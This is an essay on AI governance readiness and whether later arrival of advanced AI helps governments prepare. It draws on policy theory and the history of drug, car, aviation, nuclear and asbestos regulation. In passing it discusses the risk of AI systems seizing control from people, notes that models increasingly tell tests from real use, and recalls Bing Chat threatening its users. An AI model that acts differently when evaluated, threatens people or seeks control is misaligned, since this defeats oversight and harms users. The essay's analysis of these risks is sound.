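# Would Extra Years Before Advanced AI Leave Governments Better Prepared?

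## What does it mean for governance to be ready for advanced AI?

AI governance is the set of laws, public bodies, technical standards and international agreements through which governments influence how companies build and release artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Which models count as frontier changes every few months as developers release new ones. The debate over frontier models reflects a larger worry that advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at or above expert level, could cause a catastrophe if it fails or is misused.

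A timeline is a forecaster's estimate of how many years remain before advanced AI arrives, and timelines differ widely. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expected AI to outperform leading human AI researchers during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development, according to Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026). Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. That now counts as a long timeline, but before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, ten to twenty years was considered short.

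Lead time is the number of years between the first credible warning about a technology and the arrival of the danger. Unlike a timeline, which starts from today, it starts from the warning, so part of it has usually passed before anyone asks how much is left. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising particular safety risks at the frontier of AI. If that was the first credible warning and the danger arrives in 2035, governments have a lead time of twelve years, three of which had passed by the end of 2026.

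### Why a later date lowers some estimates of risk

Many people who expect advanced AI to arrive late also expect a lower chance of catastrophe, partly because researchers would have more years to learn how to make AI systems behave as intended, and partly because of how institutions would respond. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, sets out this reasoning for the risk that AI systems seize control from people. If AI arrives later, governments and philanthropists have longer to notice the danger and spend money on it, and society knows more by then. The final stretch of progress is probably also slower, which gives institutions some warning before they need a solution.

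Forethought's note compares two worlds. In one, AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027, with no binding international agreements on the technology. In the other, set in 2035, governments have had years to get used to it. A later date could also have a drawback, because today's models learn from human text and may be unusually easy to train towards human values, and whatever replaces them might lack that advantage. Forethought still judges takeover risk to be lower on longer timelines. That judgement depends partly on governments using the extra years to prepare. The note gives reasons to expect that they will, but doesn't check this against what governments have done in the past.

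Forecasters rely on similar expectations. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, had eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics work on their disagreement for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse with no recovery) by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that it would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. The groups' disagreements included how long AI will take to far exceed humans in every relevant domain and how adequately society will respond, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

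Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates during that exercise, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Three people are too few to support conclusions about forecasters in general. But attention is a poor reason to lower a risk estimate, because a government can be very attentive to a risk without gaining any power to check or stop anything.

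### Four tests

Governance readiness means having rules in force, people able to check compliance, legal power to act and working arrangements with other states before the danger arrives. UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017), an entry in the United Nations vocabulary for disaster risk, defines preparedness as the knowledge and capacities that governments and others develop to anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. It defines readiness more narrowly, as the ability to respond quickly and appropriately when required. By that definition, a plan contributes to readiness only to the extent that it lets somebody act when needed, so each part of readiness needs a test that an outside observer could run on any given date.

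A country has *rules in force* if a lawyer can name a provision that already binds a company planning to release a frontier model tomorrow, the step it requires (such as a safety test or a report of a serious incident), and the penalty for skipping that step. Voluntary promises don't count, and neither do statutes whose duties begin later. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the duties on general-purpose models applied only from 2 August 2025, so the EU would have failed this test for those models in between.

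*Technical capacity* is the staff, computing power, testing methods and access to models that a government needs to test AI systems itself. One test is whether its staff, given an unfamiliar frontier model, can establish within two weeks if the model could, for example, break into a well-defended network. The two-week limit is arbitrary, but it should be shorter than the gap between major releases. A government that can only read the developer's own report fails this test. Access matters as much as talent because, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains, developers keep much of their internal test data private and often run systems in-house that are more capable than any the public can use.

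A government that is ready for advanced AI has the authority to act on what its testers find. If they find something alarming, a named official can use an existing statute to order the company to delay, restrict or withdraw the model the same day. Many countries would fall short here even with excellent testers. Government testing is usually done by an AI safety or security institute, a public body that examines frontier models and researches their risks. These institutes generally have no power to block a release.

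*International arrangements.* Suppose an AI system built in one country does serious damage in another tonight. The two governments pass this test if each knows which office to call, the country where the system was built has agreed to share what it knows, and they have rehearsed the exchange. Membership of an international forum is not enough. Developers often deploy systems far from where they built them, and a firm may move to escape strict rules, so a country that does well on the other three tests can still be exposed to another country's failures.

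The four parts depend on each other. Testers who find a danger achieve little if nobody can act on the finding, and an official with broad powers but no testers has to guess when to use them. Adding up the passes, or averaging a score across the parts, will therefore make a country that lacks one of them look better prepared than it is.

None of the four tests requires strict rules. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should prepare to regulate by building strong institutions, giving them flexible powers and securing the information they will need. They would leave heavier restrictions until the case for them is clear. A country following this advice could pass all four tests with little more than reporting duties on companies and an emergency power in reserve. Someone who thinks the danger could arrive before officials recognise it would want more than that,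 and the disagreement is about how much warning governments will get.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, comes closest to applying these tests internationally. It scores 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. For each part of readiness, the table pairs a broad indicator with a more operational one and gives the number of countries with "relatively stable arrangements".

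| Part of readiness | Broad indicator | Countries (of 24) | Operational indicator | Countries (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | Laws, policies and ethical rules | more than half | Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 |
| Technical capacity | Safety research and risk modelling | 11 | Adversarial testing, system evaluation and safety audits | fewer than 10 |
| Authority to act | Cross-agency coordination and dedicated regulators | more than half | Risk mitigation and deployment control | 5 |
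| International arrangements | Participation in international mechanisms | 14 | Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 7 |

The operational figure is the lower one in every row. The figures match the four tests only loosely, especially for authority, since deployment control covers technical safeguards as well as legal orders. Relying on public evidence also biases the scores, because a well-documented mechanism that nobody uses can score high and a capable team that publishes nothing can score low. The sample was hand-picked, military uses were left out, and scores from a single date cannot show whether any country is improving. Still, quirks of scoring are unlikely to explain the overall pattern, which is that countries have joined initiatives and written policies more often than they have built the capacity to respond to a crisis.

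### Activity and readiness

Accounts of progress in AI governance lean heavily on activity, such as bills introduced, summits held and strategies published, probably because it is easy to count. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* reported that on 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke of an urgent need for nations to keep AI under human control, and that he has vowed to put guard-rails on AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His words did not change the answer to any of the four tests of readiness.

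Public support alone does not make AI safety rules law. The podcast host Rob Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want to keep such rules even if they slow development. A strong bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster and, if the president vetoed it, 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override the veto.

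Published rankings of "AI readiness" can also mislead because most of them measure how well a country can use AI. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a paper about preparing for the possibility of sentient machines, describes the Oxford Insights index as an assessment of 188 governments' capacity to implement AI, and the International Monetary Fund's as a measure of economic preparedness. A country could rank near the top of either without being able to test a frontier model. Even on these measures, having a strategy is not enough, because some governments lack the means to carry theirs out. Sub-Saharan Africa scores well below every other region on the Oxford index, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, traces part of the gap to weak infrastructure and data governance, according to *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026).

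Activity is still useful as an input to readiness. A bill that fails this year may supply the text for a law in three years, and diplomats who meet at summits learn whom to call. An observer should record activity separately from readiness itself.

### A moving target

A government's readiness depends on the AI systems it has to deal with. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed.

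An institution can improve every year and still fall further behind. Let *G* be what a government can handle and *C* what current AI systems demand of it, so that its relative readiness is *R = G / C*. If *G* grows by a factor of *g* each year and *C* by a factor of *c*, then *R* is multiplied by *g / c* each year. One crude proxy for *C* is the length of coding task that AI agents complete reliably, which rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year (Bengio et al., February 2026), so *c* is roughly 3. Suppose a testing institute expands by half every year, which is fast for a public body. If both rates hold for four years, the institute will be about five times its original size, but its relative readiness will have fallen to a sixteenth of its starting level.

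The real decline could be much gentler, because a task three times as long need not take three times the effort to test. The ratio also matters more for some parts of readiness than for others. A legal power to halt a release works much the same on a strong model as on a weak one, but technical capacity and the definitions in rules go out of date quickly. For example, some current rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but developers can now raise performance by using more computation when the model answers, which the threshold doesn't count. Tests also become less reliable. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a method that gave a sound answer in 2024 may give a false one in 2026, although nobody has cut a budget or repealed a law.

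The demands on governance may also be growing faster. Daily Maverick reported that METR, an independent organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous rate, though this covers only one company and one set of tasks. If advanced AI arrives late, however, capabilities will probably have grown more slowly along the way, giving institutions a better chance of keeping up. That helps less if progress stalls for a decade and then resumes with a jump.

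### Four hypotheses about how readiness changes

Whether extra years help depends on what moves readiness, and four hypotheses cover the main possibilities.

- **Steady maturation:** readiness grows year by year without any crisis.
- **Crisis response:** readiness stays flat until a shocking event and then jumps.
- **Prepared response:** events set the date of action, and work done beforehand sets its speed and quality.
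- **Erosion:** readiness drains away through repeal, budget cuts, departures, lobbying or fading attention.

Readiness can follow more than one pattern at once, even in the same country. A testing institute may hire steadily for five years while the legislature waits for a disaster before giving anyone the power to act on the institute's findings. Those powers may then weaken once the public loses interest.

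## Why might extra time help, and why might policy wait for a crisis?

Extra years could leave governments better prepared by giving officials time to learn how the technology works, researchers time to collect evidence of harm, civil servants time to draft rules and test them on a small scale, and universities time to train a regulator's future staff. This work takes years, but it doesn't require a disaster. Yet political scientists have found that governments often leave a known problem alone for a long time and then legislate in a rush, and scholars of technology have given reasons why control tends to come late.

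### What can improve without a crisis

Some of the best support for the idea that policy matures steadily over time comes from environmental and safety regulation. Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that managing a risk takes both knowledge of what causes the harm and control, meaning the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to act on that knowledge. In his account, campaigners for tighter rules often lose their first one or two attempts, but their case gets stronger with time. As an industry grows, its defenders find it harder to claim that its pollution is too small to matter, and as engineers develop cleaner methods, it gets harder to claim that nothing can be done. Emissions controls on cars did eventually catch up, though only after millions of polluting cars were on the road.

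Parson counts this as success only if nature does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would not meet that condition. Car regulators also learned from cars themselves, whereas officials waiting for advanced AI can learn only from weaker systems. If advanced AI arrives in 2045, nearly two decades of watching weaker systems will help to the extent that they fail in the same ways as advanced AI.

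Some risks are also easier to manage than others. A new engine may be unfamiliar, but its exhaust contains chemicals that regulators already understand. Less is known about the risks of nuclear power and aviation, but a limited number of skilled organisations run the equipment, and almost everyone accepts the need for strict precautions. Parson places AI in a harder group, which he calls weakly defined technologies. The term "AI" covers many different activities, so a rule for AI in general can restrict harmless uses, miss dangerous ones or be easy to sidestep. Parson wrote before frontier models existed. Only a few companies can build these models, so they are a little more like reactors, at least until the companies release them for anyone to copy.

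### Why control tends to come late

The best-known explanation comes from *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it is harmful and still be able to change it. Early on they can change it, but they know too little to justify doing so. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes Collingridge's own summary of this stage, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Later the harm is plain, but companies, workers and customers have adapted to the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

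If Collingridge is right, a government that only gains extra years will understand AI better but find it harder to control, because the technology will have become entrenched. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the remedies he favoured instead of better forecasting, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes, and managing entrenchment. For example, a hospital can switch off a faulty AI system if it can still run on its old procedures, but not if it has dismissed the staff who knew them. If hospitals, banks and ministries come to depend on the same few models over ten years, a government could end up less able to act than it was at the start, even though its officials know far more.

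Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives a different reason for delay. In 2011 he described a "pacing problem", a growing gap between the speed of science and technology and that of legal and ethical oversight. According to Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021), he says political inertia and the public's appetite for new products widen the gap, so a law may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

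Technology Liberation Front treats Collingridge's dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem, but the two have different implications if advanced AI arrives late. If the problem is that technology advances faster than policy, slower technical progress narrows the gap. But it does little about entrenchment, because businesses keep building the existing systems into their work.

Marchant's preferred response is soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court directly enforces. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he points out that the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology 15 years after people insisted that only binding law could govern it. Soft law is quicker but often lacks any means of enforcement. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes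 for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were met. Those programmes do not count as rules in force, but they may lead to such rules, since courts can hold a company liable for damage if it ignored principles that the rest of its industry follows.

### Long stability and sudden bursts

*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) attributes jumps in policy to the limits of political attention. Slow lawmaking alone would not explain them. A government cannot debate every issue at once, so it leaves most to small communities of specialists, who make modest adjustments out of public view. The president and Congress deal with prominent issues one or a few at a time.

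Sometimes a single interest dominates one of these communities, which Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. A simple, favourable image helps the monopoly survive. Civilian nuclear power had such an image while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. Pressure for change meets resistance and dies down. Once the image changes, the monopoly is in danger. People who had stayed out of the issue now claim a say in it, press coverage attracts politicians, and their hearings attract more coverage.

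American crime policy went through such a burst in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, public concern about it and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together, while crime was rising and cities faced major disorder. Congress passed a large crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention then stopped moving together, and the issue went back to the specialists.

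Bursts of policy change don't always need a disaster. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a sandpile, where grains added one at a time eventually cause a landslide. A law passed after a minor scandal may therefore owe more to ten years of rising pressure than to the scandal, even if the timing suggests otherwise. The theory also gives some reason to think gains can last, because the institutions created during a burst tend to stay in place after the public loses interest.

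Focusing events are sudden, relatively rare events, such as disasters, that draw the attention of officials and the public to a problem. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), the political scientist Thomas Birkland found that most of them change which issues dominate debate in their field. They can also prompt interest groups to mobilise, some to contain the issue and others to widen it.

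However, attention does not reliably lead to legislation. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, but the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less effect. Birkland attributes the difference to the spill's visible damage and the already polarised politics of nuclear power. Birkland (2018) also warns against assuming that events speed up the adoption of policies that address the real problem.

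AI could produce two kinds of focusing event. In an incident, an AI system causes or nearly causes real harm. In a capability shock, AI publicly demonstrates an ability that officials had not expected so soon. If visible damage matters as much as Birkland's comparison suggests, a capability shock will usually do less to prompt legislation than an incident, because it has not yet caused any damage.

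### How Kingdon's three streams connect preparation and crisis

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* explains how slow preparation and sudden attention can work together. In his account, three "streams" of activity run largely independently, and major change becomes possible when they meet. He rejected the orderly picture in which politicians identify a problem, officials work out the options and politicians pick the best one. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes what happens in each stream.

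The *problem stream* is the competition for officials' attention. Officials take seriously only a few of the many problems they could worry about. A disaster may draw their attention to an issue, but it rarely holds it unless it confirms a worry they already had. Attention also lasts longer when officials know of a solution, so preparation can affect how long a crisis stays on the agenda as well as what governments do about it.

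Researchers, civil servants, legislative staff and lobbyists develop proposals in the *policy stream*. They circulate papers, hold hearings, introduce bills that fail, and revise their proposals. Kingdon, in a passage reproduced in University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, calls this "softening up" and says that it often takes years. Proposals are more likely to survive if they are technically workable, fit the specialists' values, have a tolerable cost and stand some chance of acceptance by the public and elected politicians. Many were first developed for a different problem, so the most readily available proposal after a crisis may fit that crisis badly.

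The *politics stream* supplies the motive and the votes. It shifts with elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), smaller changes can also matter, such as a new judge or a quarrel between parties.

A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, an available solution and political will coincide. Someone still has to connect the three, usually a persistent advocate whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

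Suppose a law allowing officials to withdraw a dangerous AI model takes 24 months to write and negotiate, but the political window for passing it lasts only six. Unless specialists have already done 18 months of the work, the window will close before the law is ready. The prepared response hypothesis rests on this reasoning, and it suggests specific ways the four slow processes could help. For example, evidence gathered in quiet years makes the problem easier to recognise, and trained specialists have a draft ready when politicians ask for one.

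Extra years also allow more policy windows to open. If a window has a 10% chance of opening in any given year, a finished proposal has a 41% chance of getting at least one within five years and a 79% chance within fifteen. This calculation treats the years as independent and assumes that the proposal stays usable, but a draft that defines frontier models by today's methods may become outdated. It also assumes that society survives the event that opens the window.

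### The evidence dilemma and the value of waiting

Quiet years are useful for drafting rules, but a government that also passes them then risks locking in bad ones. If it waits, it may act too late. Bengio and colleagues describe this choice as the evidence dilemma.

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues for patience using the financial concept of a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that holds one can wait for better information before committing money. Regulators hold a similar option, and they may use it up by passing a rule now. Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated, since American agencies already have consumer-protection and product-recall powers. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

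To see what the option is worth, suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that some type of AI system is dangerous. If it is, a rule would prevent harm worth 100. The rule would cost 40 whether or not the danger is real, and it could not be repealed.

- Passing the rule now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10.
- Waiting a year, learning the truth and passing the rule only if the danger is real is worth 0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30.

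Waiting comes out better by 20, but only because the example assumes that the rule will work just as well in a year and that officials will know the truth by then.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that a rule may work less well later, so the case for intervening can weaken even as information improves. Closing a border, for example, does most good before an infection has spread, when officials know least about it. If only a share *s* of the harm is still preventable after a year, waiting is worth 0.5 × (100*s* − 40), which is less than acting now whenever *s* is below 0.6.

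Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenge the assumption that officials will know more in a year. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they argue that companies hold much of the relevant evidence and have little reason to release it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because the documents could be used against them in court. A government that insists on evidence before making any rules may therefore block the rules that would have produced that evidence.

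Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but they see weak evidence as a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their list of 15 measures includes registering frontier models with the government, reporting risk assessments and serious incidents, and protecting whistleblowers.

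Casper and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They reply that leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding ones. The second is that reporting duties will lead to heavier rules later. They respond that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that heavier rules were needed. They are less convincing on cost. They call the downside of registration practically negligible because it is small compared with the risks of AI, but they don't estimate what compliance would cost or how much a registry would reduce those risks. Reports also do little good if no official can assess them.

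Rinehart and Casper and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Rinehart says detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, and most of the 15 measures are means of detection. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments will learn enough without forcing companies to share information. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on frontier models, because developers hold most of the test data.

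Governments can also limit the damage from early mistakes. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends rules with scheduled reviews as the default for new technologies. In the example, suppose that only 5 of the rule's cost of 40 falls in the first year, and that the rule lapses if the danger turns out not to be real. Acting now is then worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 5 = 27.5, which is nearly as much as waiting under ideal conditions, and it avoids the risk of acting too late. But a rule that lapses easily may also lapse for bad reasons, such as lobbying or a change of government.

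### What each hypothesis predicts

These theories are easy to fit to events after the fact. Once a law has passed, for example, anyone can say that Kingdon's streams must have met. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that applied his framework between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, but they question whether researchers can define its parts precisely enough to measure their effects.

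A fair test needs evidence from before the shock. If legislators pass a text that specialists drafted years earlier, that favours prepared response over crisis response, while a text written from scratch favours crisis response. Countries can also be compared, because news of a capability shock reaches them all at about the same time. If preparation matters, those with drafts and trained staff should act sooner and make fewer mistakes. The predictions below concern the four tests of readiness, so speeches and summits don't count.

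| Hypothesis | In quiet years | After a shock | Once attention fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady maturation | Binding rules, testing staff, legal powers and agreements with other states grow at a fairly even pace | The pace hardly changes | Growth continues as before |
| Crisis response | Readiness stays flat, and governments have few usable drafts | Readiness jumps as governments write new laws and set up new bodies from scratch | Readiness levels off at its new height until the next shock |
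| Prepared response | Drafts, trial schemes and trained staff accumulate, but few new powers take effect | Governments with drafts and staff ready act quickly and well, while others act slowly or badly | New rules keep working, and specialists prepare for the next window |
| Erosion | Budgets shrink, experts leave and rules go out of date | Readiness recovers briefly or not at all | Legislators repeal or delay rules, posts stay empty and earlier gains disappear |

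## How long did earlier technologies go without safety rules?

Older technologies offer a first check on these predictions because the dates of the warnings, disasters and laws are on record. In four American industries (medicines, cars, aviation and nuclear power), the main safety law or reform came two to 24 years after an early warning. Britain took a century to ban asbestos. Each lag is the wait for a particular kind of rule, since most of these industries had some rules in the meantime. For example, a federal statute had covered American medicines since 1906, and states licensed drivers decades before Congress regulated car design.

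### Medicines

The 1906 Act let the US government take sellers of adulterated or mislabelled medicines to court, but nobody had to test a medicine before selling it. In 1933 Walter Campbell, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), discussed the law with an adviser to President Roosevelt, and Roosevelt authorised a revision the same day, according to FDA Consumer's *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981). A senator introduced the resulting bill that June, but Congress still had not passed it four years later.

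In September 1937 a Tennessee company began shipping a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors had already used safely as a tablet and a powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

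The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered 234 of the 240 gallons. It could charge the company with misbranding only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to recover it. In terms of the four tests, the FDA had the staff to act on the danger but almost no legal power to do so. Roosevelt signed a new Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. It required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

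The next big change followed thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. German medical journals reported nerve damage in long-term users in 1960, and in November 1961 a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, told the manufacturer he suspected the drug caused birth defects. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of affected babies worldwide at more than 10,000. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had withheld approval because the safety data were too weak. The American licensee had still given the drug to more than 1,200 doctors for trials, and they gave it to about 20,000 patients. The FDA linked birth defects in 17 American babies to the drug.

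The *Washington Post* ran a front-page story about Kelsey on 15 July 1962, according to the news site Capital & Main. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments 87 days later. The amendments required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and manufacturers could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had missed a deadline, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

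### Cars, aircraft and reactors

In 1942 the crash researcher Hugh DeHaven published a study of people who had survived long falls, and concluded that better design could also make car and aircraft crashes much more survivable. A House subcommittee held hearings on car safety in 1956, but Congress passed no general law until after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in November 1965. A few months later General Motors admitted that it had had Nader investigated, which brought him far more publicity. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966. No single crash prompted the law. About 50,000 Americans died on the roads that year, but usually one or a few at a time.

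Disaster was only part of the reason for aviation's first federal safety law. In 1921 government advisers recommended federal regulation of civil flying, and much of the industry wanted it because companies doubted the public would fly without it. The loss of a Navy airship in 1925 added to the pressure for a presidential inquiry into aviation. The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 then gave the Commerce Department power to license pilots and certify aircraft.

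In December 1955, a government study group warned that air traffic had outgrown the system for controlling it. On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Congress did not create an independent Federal Aviation Agency until August 1958, after two more collisions that spring, each between an airliner and a military jet.

Nuclear power differs from the other cases because Congress required federal licenses for civilian reactors before any commercial plant opened. The accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979 therefore led to changes in an existing system. A relief valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant in September 1977, and an engineer at the company that designed both reactors had asked for clearer instructions to operators.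 In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted an action plan covering operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list compiled by the research group AI Impacts, describes the physical harm as too small to measure and says that the accident reinforced safety rules that were already tightening.

### Asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case studies of neglected hazards, starts its history of asbestos in 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was damaging workers' health. In 1930 a government study found lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined, and in two-thirds of those with more than 20 years in the job. Britain issued dust-control rules in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing industry,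 and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. Researchers firmly linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, another cancer, in 1960. Britain completed its ban in 1999.

Asbestos is the strongest case here against relying on time alone. Officials kept learning more about the harm but did little to control it for most of the century. Builders and manufacturers had come to depend on a cheap, fireproof material, as Collingridge's account of entrenchment predicts. The diseases also take decades to appear, so no single event showed the full damage.

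### The lags side by side

| Case | Early warning | Trigger | Law or reform | Warning to law | Trigger to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, 1938 | June 1933: bill to replace the 1906 Act | October 1937: reports of sulfanilamide deaths | June 1938: Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 5 years | 8 months |
| Medicines, 1962 | 1960: reports of nerve damage | July 1962: press coverage of thalidomide | October 1962: Kefauver-Harris Amendments | about 2 years | 3 months |
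| Cars | 1942: DeHaven's study | November 1965: Nader's book | September 1966: vehicle safety Act | 24 years | 10 months |
| Aviation, 1926 | 1921: advisers recommend regulation | No clear trigger | May 1926: Air Commerce Act | 5 years | – |
| Aviation, 1958 | December 1955: study group's report | June 1956: Grand Canyon collision | August 1958: Federal Aviation Act | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 2 months |
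| Nuclear power | September 1977: valve failure in Ohio | March 1979: Three Mile Island | May 1980: action plan | 2 years 8 months | 14 months |
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898: Deane's report | No clear trigger | 1931: dust rules; 1999: full ban | 33 years; 101 years | – |

Governments acted within about two years of every clear trigger, and usually within 14 months. The table gives only the dates of the laws, not the drafting that came before them, so it is weaker support for crisis response than a quick reading suggests.

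### How much of each law existed before the trigger

Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* describes one of these lags in unusual detail. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the 1933 bill, admits to being biased, but he supports his account with dates and votes from the congressional record. He says there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. The affected industries also expected one and concentrated on narrowing it.

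The extra time both helped and harmed the bill. The drafters fixed defects and answered reasonable complaints, but trade associations persuaded Congress to remove or weaken much of what remained. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to limit the government's power to seize a mislabelled product in several places at once. In 1936 the House rejected, by 190 votes to 70, a compromise that would have let the FDA police advertising that affected health. Ballentine writes that most of the arguments were over by 1937, but Cavers describes fights over advertising and court review that continued well into 1938. Even after the deaths, Congress left advertising with the Federal Trade Commission rather than the FDA, and apple growers, who disliked limits on pesticide residues, won a new way to challenge the rules in court.

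The requirement to show that a new drug is safe before selling it came only after the poisonings. Cavers concedes that the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier bills. The drafters had not proposed a general licensing system in 1933, which he thought would have been politically impractical and perhaps beyond the science of the time. After the deaths, a senator introduced a bill requiring official clearance for new drugs, and the Senate passed it without debate. Congress then added a similar clause to the larger bill. Five years of preparation had produced most of the Act, but not this clause, which would have stopped the elixir.

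The 1962 amendments grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's concern that patients were paying too much for drugs and that advertising misled them. He opened hearings on the industry in 1959, but his bill lacked support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy. After thalidomide, he reintroduced it with safety provisions that the FDA had drafted. The price controls were dropped, but many other parts of his bill survived, as the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* notes. Kefauver had helped to revive the bill in July 1962, when it was losing momentum, by alerting the press to thalidomide's effects, acting as what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur.

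That history helps explain why the law was an imperfect response to the disaster. Greene and Podolsky (2012), in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, single out the FDA's new authority to demand proof that a drug works, but thalidomide was an effective sedative whose problem was safety. *Two thalidomide disasters*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes drug researchers who say the amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the American market, because the standard animal tests of the time would have missed the danger. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* makes a similar point about tests on rats and mice and calls the testing rules "crisis-driven regulatory panic".

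These critics have a point about the approval rules, but American patients received thalidomide through loosely supervised trials. The amendments addressed this by requiring companies to give the FDA detailed trial plans and report the results. The 1938 Act, passed after the previous crisis, also helped by giving Kelsey the power to withhold approval.

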